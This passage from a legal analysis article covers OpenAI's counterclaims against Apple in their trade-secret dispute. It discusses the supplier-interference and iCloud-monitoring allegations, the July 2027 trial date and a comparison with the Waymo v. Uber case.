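OpenAI would have some difficulty with its own arguments here. It criticised Apple's complaint for describing kinds of information, and most of its own description does the same, although it can point to a particular set of files. The man also sent himself those files while he worked for OpenAI. In the xAI case, OpenAI argued that a new employer is not liable merely because a recruit copied files before he arrived. By that reasoning, the hundred files alone would not make Apple liable.

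The presentation is therefore the more important allegation, because senior executives who heard OpenAI's unreleased plans from someone who had just worked there would have reason to know that he was breaking a duty of secrecy. But OpenAI told the court only that it understood the presentation had taken place. Apple has asked Davila to infer that candidates revealed secrets to Tan, so it could hardly object if OpenAI asked for a similar inference about the presentation.

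### The counterclaims

OpenAI filed its counterclaims on November 27. The 81-page document contains 12 counterclaims, according to *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (Pritchard, 2026). *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Faisal, 2026) lists their legal bases as federal trade secret law, interference with contracts, and California's unfair competition law.

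OpenAI went further in its claims about the returning employee than it had in October, saying that stealing the documents "may have been his reason for joining OpenAI in the first place", according to Inquisitr. It based this on the timing. Somebody who emails himself files on his last day may have planned it for six months, but he may also have decided that week to keep copies of his work. The quoted passage does not accuse Apple of sending him.

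The supplier claims are new. OpenAI accuses Apple of "coercing and threatening" companies that work for both of them, and of demanding to know which of their people are on OpenAI projects. To win damages for interference with a contract in California, OpenAI would have to show that Apple knew of the contract, acted to disrupt it, succeeded, and caused a loss. Press accounts do not identify a supplier that dropped or delayed OpenAI's work. Apple says one of its partners performed a reserved process for OpenAI, so it could reply that it had reason to ask who was doing the work. Claims on both sides could depend on the terms of Apple's supplier contracts.

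OpenAI still says that Apple encourages staff to use personal accounts for work, but it has turned this defence into an accusation. It now says that Apple makes it hard for people to separate the accounts when they leave, and keeps access to them afterwards so that it can "monitor and ensnare" anyone who joins a competitor. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier complaint that Apple was careless. A jury might wonder why a company that watches former employees so closely didn't notice Liu's downloads for weeks.

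Pritchard reports that OpenAI accuses Apple of reading the iMessages of Liu, a former engineer. The defendants say Apple's lawsuit relied on unauthorised monitoring of his messages after he left. Apple could have had access for a time through the colleague who stayed signed in to Liu's iCloud account, but it says it found the messages it quotes on work laptops. Even if OpenAI is right, judges in civil cases do not automatically exclude improperly obtained evidence.

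An Apple spokesperson called the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract" and said the court had already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information. That order came from the October agreement, not from a finding against OpenAI. The spokesperson also said the case was about deliberate theft and "not about inadvertent retention of Apple information". That seems to exclude the former employees who forgot to return a laptop or whose files kept syncing. This distinction also makes intent central to the new allegations against Tan, because the defendants say iCloud synced his files by accident.

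Apple ordinarily has 21 days to respond to counterclaims, which would make its deadline about December 18. It can move to dismiss them, and Davila would then judge OpenAI's allegations by the plausibility standard that OpenAI wanted him to apply to Apple's.

### The trial date

The trial is set for July 2027, on July 19 according to Inquisitr. That is a little over a year after Apple sued, which is quick for a dispute of this size. Because Liu has an arbitration clause, the trial would not cover Apple's demand for damages from him.

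A jury is unlikely to hear about all 481 trade secrets. Waymo began its 2017 case against Uber with 121 and went to trial on eight after the judge told it to narrow the list. If Davila tells Apple to do the same, Apple will have to choose the secrets it can describe precisely and trace to a defendant. The Waymo trial also began about a year after the complaint, but only after the judge had postponed it twice, the second time because new evidence emerged shortly before the trial was due to start.
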